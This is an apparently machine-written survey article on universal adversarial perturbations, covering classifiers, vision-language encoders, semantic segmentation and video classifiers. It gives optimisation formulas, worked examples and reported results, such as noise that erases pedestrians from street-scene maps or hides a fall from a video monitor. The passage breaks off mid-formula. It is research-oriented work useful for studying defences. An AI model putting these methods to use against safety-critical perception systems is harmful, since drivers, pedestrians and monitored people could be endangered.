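# Universal adversarial perturbations against segmentation, detection, speech and video models

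## Universal perturbations and models that output more than one label

A universal adversarial perturbation is a fixed pattern of noise, computed in advance, that makes a machine-learning model fail on most inputs it is added to. It is a special case of the adversarial example, an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a neural network give a wrong output although a person would notice little or nothing. Most adversarial examples are input-specific, so the attacker must run a new optimisation for every photograph or recording. With a universal perturbation, the attacker runs the optimisation once and then adds the result to new inputs without further access to the model. This makes it possible to attack inputs that are not available beforehand, such as live speech or the next frame from a camera.

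Universal perturbations were first found in image classifiers, which give a whole image one label. Many systems produce more than one label, such as a label for every pixel, a list of objects with their positions, or a written sentence. Others take in sound or video, which change over time. In 2017 it was unclear whether one fixed pattern could fool these systems too, and there were decent reasons to expect that it could not.

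### One pattern against an image classifier

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, which appeared at a computer-vision conference in 2017, looked for a single small change that would fool a classifier on nearly all natural images. Write k(x) for the label that the classifier gives to image x, and δ for the perturbation. The perturbation has to satisfy two constraints:

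$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_x\big(k(x+\delta)\neq k(x)\big)\ \ge\ r$$

The first constraint is that no pixel value may change by more than ε, the budget. The second is that the label must change on at least a share r of images. The fooling rate is the share of images whose label actually changes. It differs slightly from the error rate, since the label can also change on an image that the classifier already had wrong.

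The attack was white-box, meaning the attacker had full access to the model's weights and gradients. The algorithm starts from a blank pattern and goes through a set of training images one at a time. If the current pattern changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. If not, it computes the smallest extra change that would push the image across the classifier's decision boundary, adds that change to the pattern, and shrinks the result to fit the budget. It makes several passes until the fooling rate on the training images is high enough.

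The patterns were computed from 10,000 images with a budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, about 4% of the range. They fooled six networks of the time on between 77.8% (VGG-19) and 93.7% (VGG-F) of 50,000 new images. The rates on the training images were almost the same, so overfitting was slight. Even a pattern computed from 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. The patterns also transferred, meaning that they worked on models other than the one used to compute them. The VGG-19 pattern fooled each of the other five networks more than 53% of the time. Retraining on perturbed images helped only a little, since a newly computed pattern still changed VGG-F's label on 76.2% of images. After a second round of retraining, the figure was 80.0%.

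Later methods achieved higher fooling rates on the same task. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) lists a rate of 97.4% on VGG-16, compared with 78.3% for the original algorithm.

Newer image models have the same weakness. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, attacked CLIP encoders, which map pictures and text into a shared numerical space and supply the visual part of many vision-language models. They computed one pattern on a pool of up to 64 surrogate models (models the attacker can access and uses in place of the target) and tested it on nine encoders outside the pool. At a budget of 12, the pattern removed an average of 75.6% of the encoders' classification accuracy across eight datasets, and 63.4% on ImageNet. With a single surrogate, the average was 48.4%. The same pattern also lowered the caption scores of complete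 vision-language models, by 64.1% for BLIP-2 and 29.6% for LLaVA-7B on one standard set of images.

Commercial systems are harder to study because their weights are secret. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, optimised patterns on open encoders, with a perturbation budget of 16, so that adding one to any photograph would make a commercial model describe a picture the attacker chose. On new photographs, their success rate exceeded that of the best earlier universal method by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 points on Gemini 2.0. Both models have since had successors, which these results do not cover.

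### The general form of the attack

The image-by-image algorithm is slow, and nothing guarantees that it converges. Most later work replaces it with one optimisation problem, which also covers models with outputs other than a label. For training inputs x₁ to x_N and a model f, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(T(x_i,\delta)),\,y_i\big)$$

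The attacker looks for the δ within the budget that brings the model's output as close as possible, on average over many inputs, to a desired output y. They have three choices to make.

The function T applies δ to the input. An additive perturbation is noise added to the input, so T(x, δ) = x + δ. A patch is a visible, printable pattern that replaces a small region of the image. A prepended perturbation is a short sound placed before the speech, which stays unchanged. For patches and prepended sounds, limiting the area or duration often matters more than limiting each value.

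In a targeted attack, y is the output that the attacker chose, and the attack succeeds only if the model gives that output. In an untargeted attack, y is the correct or original output, and the attack succeeds if the model's output is wrong in any way. The untargeted attacker minimises the negative of the usual loss to drive the model away from y.

L measures the remaining distance, and it has to change smoothly with δ because the method follows gradients. Final outputs such as words or boxes change in jumps, so attackers compute L from the scores that the model uses to produce those outputs. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019), Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues raised the speech recogniser's own training loss and counted wrong letters only to check whether the attack had succeeded.

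Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* that the standard classification loss has no upper limit, so a pattern could maximise the average loss by making the loss on one image very large without changing the labels of the others. They therefore cap the loss on each image at a fixed value.

The optimisation repeats a short step. In a small example, two training images, A and B, have three pixels each, the budget is 10, the step size is 4 and the pattern so far is δ = (8, −3, 0). The gradient, the rate at which the loss grows as each value of δ grows, is (−0.06, 0.02, 0.05) for image A and (−0.02, 0.04, −0.01) for image B.

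- The average gradient is (−0.04, 0.03, 0.02).
- Each value of δ moves by 4 against the sign of its average gradient, which gives (12, −7, −4).
- The value 12 exceeds the budget, so the projection cuts it to 10. The new pattern is (10, −7, −4).

An image with pixel values (120, 64, 200) now becomes (130, 57, 196). To a first approximation, the step lowers the loss by 0.40 on image A and by 0.16 on image B. An input-specific attack on image B would have raised the third value instead of lowering it, and would have gained 0.24. A universal perturbation involves many such compromises, which is one reason it usually needs a larger budget. Shafahi and colleagues note that on ImageNet, input-specific perturbations can often do considerable damage with a budget of 2, whereas earlier universal ones had used 10.

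When there are many training inputs, the attacker draws a new subset at each step, as *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) describes. Shafahi and colleagues found this kind of search 13 times faster than the original algorithm on ImageNet. On the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8, it reduced a network's accuracy from 95.2% to 13.8%. In the same test, steps proportional to the raw gradient, rather than its sign, reduced accuracy only to 42.6%.

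The method has changed little. *CIVA* (2026) describes the same loop for attacks on agents that choose their actions from images, with one pattern added to every frame. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) applies an average-loss search to networks that recover a message from a noisy transmission.

### Averaging over the physical world

Everything so far assumes that the model receives the perturbation exactly as the attacker computed it, which isn't the case when the input passes through a camera or microphone. The angle of view, the lighting, the printer's colour errors and sensor noise all alter a printed pattern before it reaches the model, and the echo of the room alters sound played through a loudspeaker. Perturbations computed without accounting for these distortions tend to stop working.

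Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this using a method they called Expectation Over Transformation. At each step they drew random distortions t from a chosen range, applied them to the perturbed input, and optimised the average result. In the general form, this replaces T(x, δ) with t(T(x, δ)) and averages over t as well as x. Their best-known demonstration was a 3D-printed turtle with an altered surface pattern. In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, an ImageNet classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 and a turtle in 2. For a printed baseball, the target label was espresso, and the attack succeeded in 59 of 100 photographs. Each attack was designed for one object, but the same averaging can be used unchanged for universal attacks.

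The difference is larger for audio. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) tested targeted, input-specific examples in simulated rooms whose exact layout the attacker did not know. The success rate was 0% for examples optimised without room echo and more than 60% for those optimised over many simulated rooms.

Athalye and colleagues found that making a perturbation robust to a wider range of distortions generally requires making it larger. A purely digital test therefore provides little evidence about whether a perturbation of the same strength would work through a camera or across a room.

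### What each kind of model outputs

A semantic segmentation model assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to each pixel. A typical model first reduces the image to a coarse map of its content, then enlarges that map to full resolution. An image of 1,024 by 512 pixels gets 524,288 labels, and each label depends on a wide area of the input around its pixel, called the receptive field.

An object detector proposes a large set of candidate boxes. In many designs, each box has an objectness score, which estimates whether it contains any object, along with scores for the possible classes. The detector discards boxes that score below a threshold. One car usually produces a cluster of overlapping boxes, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it heavily. To hide an object, the noise has to push every box in its cluster below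 the threshold, because one remaining box is enough for a detection. Inventing an object is easier in this respect, since the noise only has to lift one box above the threshold.

A speech recogniser turns a recording into text of variable length. It computes probabilities for letters or word fragments along the recording, and a decoder uses them to assemble the most likely text. Designs differ considerably in how they do this.

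Speaker recognition systems condense a recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that characterises the voice. To verify an identity, the system measures how similar the embedding is to one stored earlier and accepts the speaker if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The final output may be only a yes or no, and how far adversarial noise must move the embedding to change it depends on the threshold the operator sets.

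A video classifier gives one label to a clip of many frames, so its output is as simple as an image classifier's. The input is more complicated because the attacker may not know when a clip begins.

### Measuring the damage and the noise

The basic measure for regions is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the area they cover together. If the true region has 100 pixels, the predicted region has 80, and they share 60, the IoU is 60/120, or 0.5. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) averages this over classes or objects.

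The standard score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps a true box of the same class by more than a set amount. Adding boxes in order of decreasing confidence traces a curve of precision (the share of reported boxes that are correct) against recall (the share of true objects found). Average precision summarises that curve for one class, and mAP is the mean over classes. mAP falls when objects vanish or when confident false boxes appear, so one cannot tell from a low mAP alone which of the two an attack achieved.

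The character error rate (CER) and word error rate (WER) measure how far a transcript differs from a reference text. Each is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the reference, with lengths and edits counted in characters for CER and in words for WER. If "stop" becomes "shop", the CER is 25% and the WER is 100%. Either rate can exceed 100%, because a model may insert any amount of extra text. The choice of reference also varies. Neekhara and colleagues compared the transcript of the perturbed recording with the model's own transcript of the clean one. They counted an attack as successful only when the CER exceeded 50%, reasoning that a text with one or two wrong letters is still readable.

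For the size of the noise, work on images mostly gives the budget. Work on sound uses decibels, in two ways that are easy to confuse. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares average power:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

At 0 dB the two are equally strong, and below zero the noise has more power than the speech. Relative peak loudness compares the largest single values:

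$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)=20\log_{10}\frac{\max|\delta|}{\max|x|}$$

The factor is 20 because power grows with the square of amplitude. A more negative number means quieter noise. At −32 dB, the noise peaks at about 2.5% of the speech's peak amplitude, since 10^(−32/20) ≈ 0.025. Neekhara and colleagues compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking.

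A perturbation with a peak loudness of −32 dB can have an SNR well below 32 dB, because speech has pauses and a few high peaks, while adversarial noise can stay near its limit throughout. If the typical amplitude of the speech is a tenth of its peak and the noise is always at its maximum, the SNR is only 12 dB. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2021), which compares human and machine transcribers, uses another decibel measure, computed from sound intensity with the factor 10 and with the original recording as the reference.

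### Random noise, and the problem of many outputs

Enough noise of any kind will harm a model, so a study of universal perturbations needs to compare them with random noise of the same size. A high failure rate is evidence of an adversarial effect only if the random noise does much less harm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made this comparison on the CaffeNet classifier, with the length of the noise vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) fixed at 2,000. The universal perturbation fooled the network on 85% of images, while random noise fooled it on 10%. Neekhara and colleagues made a similar comparison for speech, at equal peak amplitude, and the universal perturbation again did far more damage.

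The size of the gap is also evidence about why universal perturbations exist. The shortest way to change the label of one image is to move straight at the nearest decision boundary. If the boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, no single pattern could do much better than random noise, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated would need a length of about 20,000 to fool the network on most images. They collected the shortest label-changing directions for many images and found that these lay largely in a small common subspace. A random vector of length 2,000 confined to 100 dimensions of that subspace fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images. Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, adopt this geometric account. Zhang and colleagues present it alongside another, in which the pattern has features of its own that influence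 the network more than the photograph's content does. The two accounts seem compatible, and neither was settled when they wrote.

Both accounts concerned classifiers, where the attack has to change one label per image, whereas a segmentation model outputs half a million. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) explained why it was doubtful that an attack could succeed against so many. Because receptive fields overlap, the attacker cannot choose the noise for each output separately. A change that gives one pixel the desired label also affects its neighbours, and the gradients for two pixels may point in opposite directions. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, likewise concluded that segmentation leaves a much smaller space of workable perturbations than classification does. A universal perturbation has to be a compromise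 among the conflicting outputs for each image as well as among different images.

The argument is weaker than it looks for untargeted attacks, because more outputs also mean more places to fail. Overlapping receptive fields can help too, since noise that changes one label will often change those around it. The argument is strongest when the attacker wants a specific complete output, such as a whole map or an exact sentence. Metzen and colleagues tried this harder kind of attack first, on street scenes. At a budget of 10, a single pattern made the model assign the labels they had chosen to 91.0% of the pixels in unseen images.

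## 2017: one noise pattern imposes a chosen segmentation map or removes a class

Metzen and colleagues attacked FCN-8s, one of the first deep segmentation models. Like the typical model described earlier, it enlarges a coarse map to full size, adding detail from two finer layers on the way. They trained it on Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes in which each pixel has one of 19 classes. It reached an mIoU of 64.8% on the 500 validation images.

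The noise pattern covers 1,024 by 512 pixels with three colour values each, so it has about 1.6 million adjustable values, or three for every label in one image. The same values have to produce about 1.56 billion labels across the 2,975 training images, which is nearly 1,000 labels per value. The attacker also cannot reserve a value for a single label, because the receptive fields of neighbouring pixels overlap.

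### Two kinds of target

They defined two goals. With a static target, the model has to return the same map for every image. They had in mind a fixed surveillance camera, where an attacker could record the model's output for an empty shop and then make the model repeat it during a burglary. Cityscapes has no fixed cameras, so they tried a harder test, imposing the hand-labelled map of one arbitrary street in Mönchengladbach on photographs of other streets.

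A fixed map would soon look wrong on a moving car, so the dynamic target keeps the model's own map for each image and removes only one class, in this case pedestrians. Each pedestrian pixel takes the label of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel, so someone standing in front of a building might be labelled pavement at the feet and building at the head. Such an attack could deceive an emergency braking system without being noticed by a person who glanced at the map. Since the targets come from the model's own output, the attacker can train on any street photographs, labelled or not.

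The attacker builds these targets only for the training images. The finished pattern has to erase pedestrians from new images even though it isn't adjusted to where they are.

### How the attack handles competition between pixels

The loss for one image is the ordinary classification loss averaged over its pixels, which measures how far each pixel's prediction is from the desired label. The attacker runs the general loop described earlier for 60 steps with a step size of 1. However, weighting every pixel equally works badly when half a million outputs compete.

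The classification loss is minus the logarithm of the probability p given to the desired label. It never reaches zero, so the attacker can keep lowering it by making the model more certain about pixels that already have the desired label. Its gradient with respect to the desired label's score has size 1 − p. Suppose that 1,000 pixels already have the desired label with a probability of 0.9, while 100 others give it only 0.2. The gradients add up to 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 for the first group and 100 × 0.8 = 80 for the second. If the two groups need opposite changes to the noise, the 1,000 pixels become a little more certain and the 100 stay wrong.

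Metzen and colleagues therefore set the loss to zero for any pixel that the model assigns to the desired label with a confidence above 0.75. Those pixels then have no effect on the noise updates until changes in the noise bring their confidence back below the threshold.

The dynamic target needs a further adjustment, since pedestrians occupy few pixels. A weight ω divides the loss between the pixels to hide, O, and the background, B:

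$$J^{\omega}=\frac{1}{|O|+|B|}\Big(\omega\sum_{i\in O}L_i+(1-\omega)\sum_{i\in B}L_i\Big)$$

If pedestrians cover 1% of the image and the average loss per pixel is the same in both groups, an unweighted loss counts the background 99 times as heavily as the pedestrians. At ω = 0.99, the pedestrian term is 0.99 × 0.01 and the background term is 0.01 × 0.99, so the two goals balance. At ω = 0.9999, the terms are 0.9999 × 0.01 and 0.0001 × 0.99, which favours hiding by about 100 to 1. The results on validation images follow the weight closely:

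| Weight ω | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background pixels kept |
|---|---|---|
| none | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 92% | 86% |

Metzen and colleagues chose 0.9999, which more than doubles the share of pedestrian pixels hidden but preserves ten percentage points less of the background. Those ten points amount to far more pixels than the attack gains, because the background is so much larger. If pedestrians again cover 1% of the image, the attack hides about 2,700 more pedestrian pixels per image but loses about 52,000 background pixels, or 19 for each extra pixel hidden.

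### Overfitting and the tiled pattern

For the dynamic target, they trained the noise on the 1,700 Cityscapes images that contain pedestrians. It hid nearly 100% of the pedestrian pixels in those images in every setup they tried, so most of the failures on new images came from overfitting. A pattern as large as the image can fit the places where pedestrians stood in the training images.

As a remedy, they optimised a smaller tile and repeated it across the image. A 512 by 512 pixel tile fits twice into the frame, which halves the number of values to optimise, and its gradient is averaged over both positions as well as over the images. Smaller tiles hid more pedestrians in new images but damaged more of the background. Training on more images also helped hide pedestrians.

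The static attack needed no tiling. It used the same target for every image, and its noise was computed from all 2,975 training images. At a budget of 10, the predicted segmentation matched the target on 92.7% of pixels in the training images and 91.0% in new ones.

### What the noise achieved on new images

| Budget ε | Static map matched | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
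| 2 | 60.9% | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 80.3% | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 93% | 87% |

The static-target figures would be above zero even without an attack. Most street scenes have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides, so two unrelated maps agree on many pixels by chance. Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, ran static-target attacks on newer networks, with a different street as the target, and found that only around 50% of pixels ended up wrong. They suggest this overlap as the reason, since a successful attack leaves a pixel correct wherever the target map is correct.

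If chance agreement were also about half for the Mönchengladbach map, the 60.9% at a budget of 2 would mean that the noise had corrected the labels of roughly a fifth of the pixels that needed changing to match the map. The share would be about four fifths at a budget of 10 and more than nine tenths at 20. This rough estimate moves the point at which the attack becomes effective to a budget of around 5. The result at 10 is still remarkable, because a person looking at the perturbed photograph plainly sees the original street.

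For the dynamic target, a budget below 10 was too small even on the training images. Raising the budget from 10 to 20 hid only one more percentage point of pedestrian pixels on new images, because the remaining failures came from overfitting, which a larger budget does not fix.

The measure of hiding is also generous, because it counts a pedestrian pixel as hidden if the model gives it any other class, including the Cityscapes class "rider". A braking system might react to a supposed cyclist as it would to a pedestrian. Metzen and colleagues thought the altered maps looked patchy enough to raise suspicion on closer inspection.

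Noise computed separately for each image, which they included for comparison, achieved both goals almost perfectly but needed a new optimisation each time. For speed, Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021), in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, trained a second network to produce noise from each photograph in one pass. They also simplified the target, giving each person pixel the model's second most likely label, because filling gaps from the surroundings was slow. Within a budget of 10, their attack on FCN-8s changed 74.7% of the target pixels in Cityscapes and kept 91.4% of the rest. Their target included riders as well as pedestrians, so the figures are not strictly comparable with the universal ones. Still, access to the image evidently does not guarantee a better result if the attacker has no time to optimise.

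### Why the noise looks like the street it imposes

With some amplification, one can make out the chosen street in the static pattern, with mostly horizontal and vertical edges where the target has buildings and fences. When Metzen and colleagues gave the network the noise alone, it predicted a map very close to the target. They tentatively suggest that networks learn to tolerate changes in contrast, which is generally desirable, and so respond to a faint building texture almost as they would to a strong one.

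*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* compares universal patterns with input-specific noise for the same target. Noise made for one image both adds features of the target and weakens features of the real scene, such as the edges of particular windowsills. A universal pattern cannot weaken the scene's features because the attacker does not know where they will be, so it has to add the target's features more strongly. On an undefended FCN-8, a universal pattern needed a budget of about 20 to match 95% of the target map, while input-specific noise needed roughly 3.

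Defenders can exploit this limitation. Adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed images, usually computes separate noise for each image. The shared variant computes one pattern for each group of five images, so that the network trains mostly against added structure. Both variants lowered mIoU on clean images from 49.3% to about 45%. The budget needed for a 95% match rose to 62.5 with ordinary adversarial training and to 111.7 with the shared variant. At 111.7, nearly half the pixel range, the pattern visibly dominates the photograph. The budget needed for an untargeted universal attack rose from 8.5 to 25 with ordinary adversarial training and to 47.8 with the shared variant.

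The order reversed against input-specific noise, with budgets of 11 for ordinary training and 5.9 for the shared variant. These are all the smallest budgets that one search procedure found, using 16 images in the universal case, so a better attack might succeed with a smaller one. Still, the large gap between 20 and 111.7 suggests that a universal attack on segmentation is considerably easier to defend against than an input-specific one.

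### Damage transfers, the chosen map does not

Metzen and colleagues tested the patterns on CamVid, another set of street scenes, without readjusting them. The static pattern made the network match the chosen map on 78% of pixels. The dynamic one hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels and kept 79.6% of the background. An attacker therefore does not need photographs from the same dataset, at least if the scenes are similar.

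The static pattern computed on FCN-8s transferred to PSPNet, a stronger segmentation model, only as an untargeted attack, not as a targeted one. Adding it to PSPNet's inputs lowered the mIoU against the true labels from 75.8% to 8.8%, which made the output nearly useless. But the mIoU between that output and the chosen map was only 9.5%.

This 9.5% is not directly comparable with the 91.0% on FCN-8s. The 91.0% is a share of pixels, which large classes dominate, whereas mIoU gives the traffic-sign class the same weight as the road class. An output that matched two of the 19 classes at 90% IoU and none of the others would have an mIoU of 9.5%. Some of the overlap may therefore be road and buildings that both maps would have contained anyway, and there is little sign that PSPNet had begun to reproduce the chosen street.

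In *Improving transferability of generated universal adversarial perturbations for image classification and segmentation*, Hashemi, Bär and colleagues (2022) observed that existing attacks often transferred poorly, with low success rates on networks other than the one used to compute the noise. Their approach relied on the first layer, where different networks extract similar features. This suits untargeted attacks better than targeted ones, because corrupting early features disrupts what the later layers compute from them, while producing a particular map depends on how those layers process the features.

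### Untargeted attacks on segmentation

An attacker who only wants a wrong map has an easier task, and several groups tried different ways of computing the noise. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) trained a generator network to produce the noise instead of adjusting the noise values directly. They fed the generator a fixed random pattern, scaled its output to the budget, added it to the training images and passed the results to the model under attack. They then used the gradients to update the generator's weights. After training, the attacker needs only the one pattern that the generator produces, not the generator itself.

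For the static target of Metzen and colleagues on FCN-8s, this search gave 79.5%, 92.1% and 97.2% at budgets of 5, 10 and 20, compared with 80.3%, 91.0% and 96.3% for the direct method. The two searches are quite different, but their results differ by only about a percentage point at each budget, so the budget and the network probably set the limit here, and the search method matters little.

In the untargeted version, the generator's universal pattern reduced the mIoU of FCN-8s on Cityscapes to 12.8%, 4.0% and 2.1% at the same three budgets. Input-specific noise from a similar generator reduced it to 6.9%, 2.1% and 0.4%. For comparison, a network that labelled every pixel "road" would score about 2% if road covered 38% of the scene, because its IoU would be 38% for road and zero for the other 18 classes.

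Poursaeed and colleagues also measured how much an attacker's success falls when one pattern is used for all images. When the target was a single class label on the image classifier Inception-v3, the universal pattern succeeded on an average of 52.0% of images at a budget of 10, compared with 89.1% for input-specific noise. For the static street map, the figures were 92.1% and 96.3% of pixels. Using one pattern thus seems to reduce success much less in segmentation, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument about competing pixels. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because every pixel that matches the target map counts as a success, even if it matches by chance, whereas a class label is either right or wrong.

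Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, asked how far an attacker could get without any training images. Their method, GD-UAP, ignores the labels and tries to make the network's internal features respond as strongly as possible to the noise. It minimises

$$-\log\prod_{i=1}^{K}\|l_i(\delta)\|_2$$

where l_i(δ) is the output of the i-th convolutional layer when the network receives only the noise. Spurious activity in one layer misleads the next, and the final map suffers. Because nothing in the formula refers to classes or pixels, the same procedure also worked on classifiers and on networks that estimate depth.

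In use, the noise is added to an image whose values are far larger than its own, so a variant of the method adds the noise to random images with the same average and range as real photographs. On Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday objects, the resulting noise lowered the mIoU of FCN-8s from 65.5% to 39.1% at a budget of 10. Random noise of the same size lowered it only to 64.3%. The mIoU of a deeper network based on ResNet-101 fell less, from 74.9% to 58.7%.

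Real training images made the attack stronger, but Mopuri and colleagues had to choose which ones to use. In the Pascal VOC training set, 65.4% of pixels belong to the class "background", so the noise mainly disturbed background, which is only one of the 21 classes in the mIoU. When they kept only the 2,833 images with less than half background, the mIoU of FCN-8s fell to 28.1%. Every version of their attack uses some data, because they use 1,000 unrelated images to decide when to stop.

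They also proposed a fooling rate for tasks other than classification, which compares the perturbed output with the clean output rather than with the true labels. For segmentation, it is 100% minus the mIoU between the two maps. FCN-8s had a fooling rate of 49.4% when the attacker used no images and 67.2% with the selected images. This measure does not make a poor but stable model appear fragile just because its clean maps were wrong.

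In *PB-UAP*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2024) achieved much larger effects by adapting the attack to segmentation. They reasoned that the network uses the surrounding pixels in an object to smooth away fine noise. Their loss pushes the output away from both the true labels and the clean output. It also rewards changes to the broad, gradual variations in light and colour, which the network cannot smooth away so easily.

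At a budget of 10, this method lowered the mIoU of six convolutional networks on Cityscapes from 56.5–64.7% to 3.2–8.7%. On Pascal VOC, the same architectures fell to 9.7–18.8%. Five earlier methods left all of them at 24% or above, evidently far from the lowest mIoU an attack could reach on that dataset.

### Transformer segmenters from 2024 to 2026

FCN-8s, PSPNet and the networks that Song and colleagues attacked are all convolutional, so they process an image by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Many newer segmenters are transformers, in which each part of the image can exchange information with every other part from the first layers on. This could make them more vulnerable, because distant noise can influence the prediction at any pixel, or less vulnerable, because evidence from the undisturbed scene can do the same.

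Maag and colleagues included the static and dynamic universal attacks in a larger comparison of attacks on Cityscapes, with full access to each network. They tested three convolutional models (PIDNet, DDRNet and DeepLabv3+) and two transformers (SETR and SegFormer), whose mIoU on clean images ranged from 77.0% to 82.3%. The transformers were often more robust than the convolutional models, and SegFormer was more robust than SETR. Most of the attacks were input-specific, so this is weaker evidence about universal noise than about adversarial noise in general, but it does count against the idea that global attention makes segmentation models easy to attack.

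They also tried to detect attacks from the network's uncertainty, measured at each pixel by the entropy of the class probabilities. On DeepLabv3+, their detectors separated clean images from images with a deleted class with a score between 80 and 100, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, which is surprisingly good given how few pixels such an attack changes. Universal static noise was harder to detect than some input-specific attacks with the same target, because the network predicted large parts of the false map with high confidence. In the test, the attacker did not know about the detector. An attacker who did could add a term to the loss that keeps uncertainty low.

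*OmniPatch* (Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) used a patch instead of noise over the whole frame. The patch was a square covering 1.9% of the image, trained jointly on two surrogates, the transformer SegFormer and the convolutional PIDNet-S. The two networks' gradients often conflicted, much as those of competing pixels do within one network, so the training included a term that rewards agreement between the networks' gradients.

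The resulting patch lowered mIoU by 7 to 15 percentage points on four convolutional networks that were not used to train it. On one of them, PIDNet-M, mIoU fell from 86.8% to 73.9%, while an earlier patch trained only on PIDNet-S reduced it to 86.2%. Random patches lowered mIoU by less than one point on every network. Training on both kinds of network therefore helped the attack transfer, although two of the four networks were larger versions of the PIDNet surrogate.

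SegFormer lost the least, falling from 74.3% to 67.8%, even though the attackers had its weights and optimised the patch against it. For segmentation, these figures do not support Aggarwal and colleagues' initial view that transformers are especially sensitive to patches. However, they had to shrink the images for SegFormer, which makes the comparison less exact. The pattern is universal, but the attack chooses its position separately for each image, placing it in an uncertain region near a pole. The researchers simulated changes of scale, rotation and position during training but did not print or photograph the patch.

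These losses are moderate compared with the near-total collapse of convolutional networks under full-frame noise, as one would expect from a patch that leaves 98% of the image untouched. The patch is also untargeted, so these results do not show that an attacker could make a current transformer produce a chosen segmentation map of a street or miss the pedestrians in one. Promptable segmenters, which outline whatever object the user indicates, need different attacks because earlier universal methods for segmentation rely on pixel-level labels, as *DarkSAM* (2024) points out.

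## 2018 to 2021: video classifiers and the problem of timing

Universal perturbations suit live video because the attacker cannot know what the next frames will show. The attacker also does not know at which frame the model will start its clip, a problem that does not arise with photographs. The noise is itself a short clip, usually with a different pattern for each frame, so it may be misaligned with the clip the model processes.

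Li, Neupane and colleagues worked on both problems in *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (preprint 2018, full version 2019). They attacked C3D, a convolutional network whose filters extend over time as well as over the image, and which takes 16 consecutive frames of 112 by 112 pixels. To monitor a live stream, a system slides this window along the video and uses the successive scores to decide which action is occurring. The attacker had full access to the model and could alter the stream before it reached the classifier.

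### Why a shifted perturbation fails

Call the 16 noise frames p₁ to p₁₆. The attacker adds them in order and then repeats them, so frame 17 of the stream gets p₁ again. If the model's window starts at frame 1, each noise frame lands at the position for which the attacker optimised it. A window that starts at frame 5 contains frames 5 to 20:

| Position in the model's clip | 1 | 2 | … | 12 | 13 | … | 16 |
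|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame of the stream | 5 | 6 | … | 16 | 17 | … | 20 |
| Noise the attacker meant for this position | p₁ | p₂ | … | p₁₂ | p₁₃ | … | p₁₆ |
| Noise that arrives there | p₅ | p₆ | … | p₁₆ | p₁ | … | p₄ |

If the classifier's 16-frame window starts partway through the noise clip, all 16 positions get the wrong noise frame. The last noise frame, p₁₆, is also followed by the first, p₁, inside the window, a transition that never occurred during the optimisation. Knowing where the stream starts does not help much, because the windows usually overlap. If the window moves eight frames at a time, every second window starts halfway through the noise clip.

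To see how much position matters, Li and colleagues computed input-specific noise for the same frame at different positions in a clip. Noise for the fifth position had an average correlation of only 0.39 with noise for the ninth, where 1 would mean the same pattern. They also tested universal noise optimised without shifts on one clip of a person applying lipstick. It fooled C3D at offsets of 0, 1, 2 and 15 frames but failed at the other 12, including the offset of 4 in the example above. An offset of 15 is the same as a shift of one frame in the opposite direction, because the noise repeats every 16 frames.

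### Noise that works from any starting frame

Like Poursaeed and colleagues, Li and colleagues trained a generator network to produce the noise, in their case a 16-frame clip with a budget of 10. They also wanted the attack to be hard to notice. If every action in a care home got a strange label, the operator would suspect a fault, so the noise should hide only one action, such as a fall, and leave the other labels unchanged. The attacker cannot time the noise to a fall, because nobody knows in advance when one will happen.

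Write Q(x) for the probability that the model gives to the correct label of clip x, T for the training clips of the target class and S for all others. The generator learns to produce a noise clip p that minimises

$$\sum_{o}\Big(\lambda\sum_{x\in T}-\log\big[1-Q(x+p^{(o)})\big]\;+\sum_{x\in S}-\log Q(x+p^{(o)})\Big)$$

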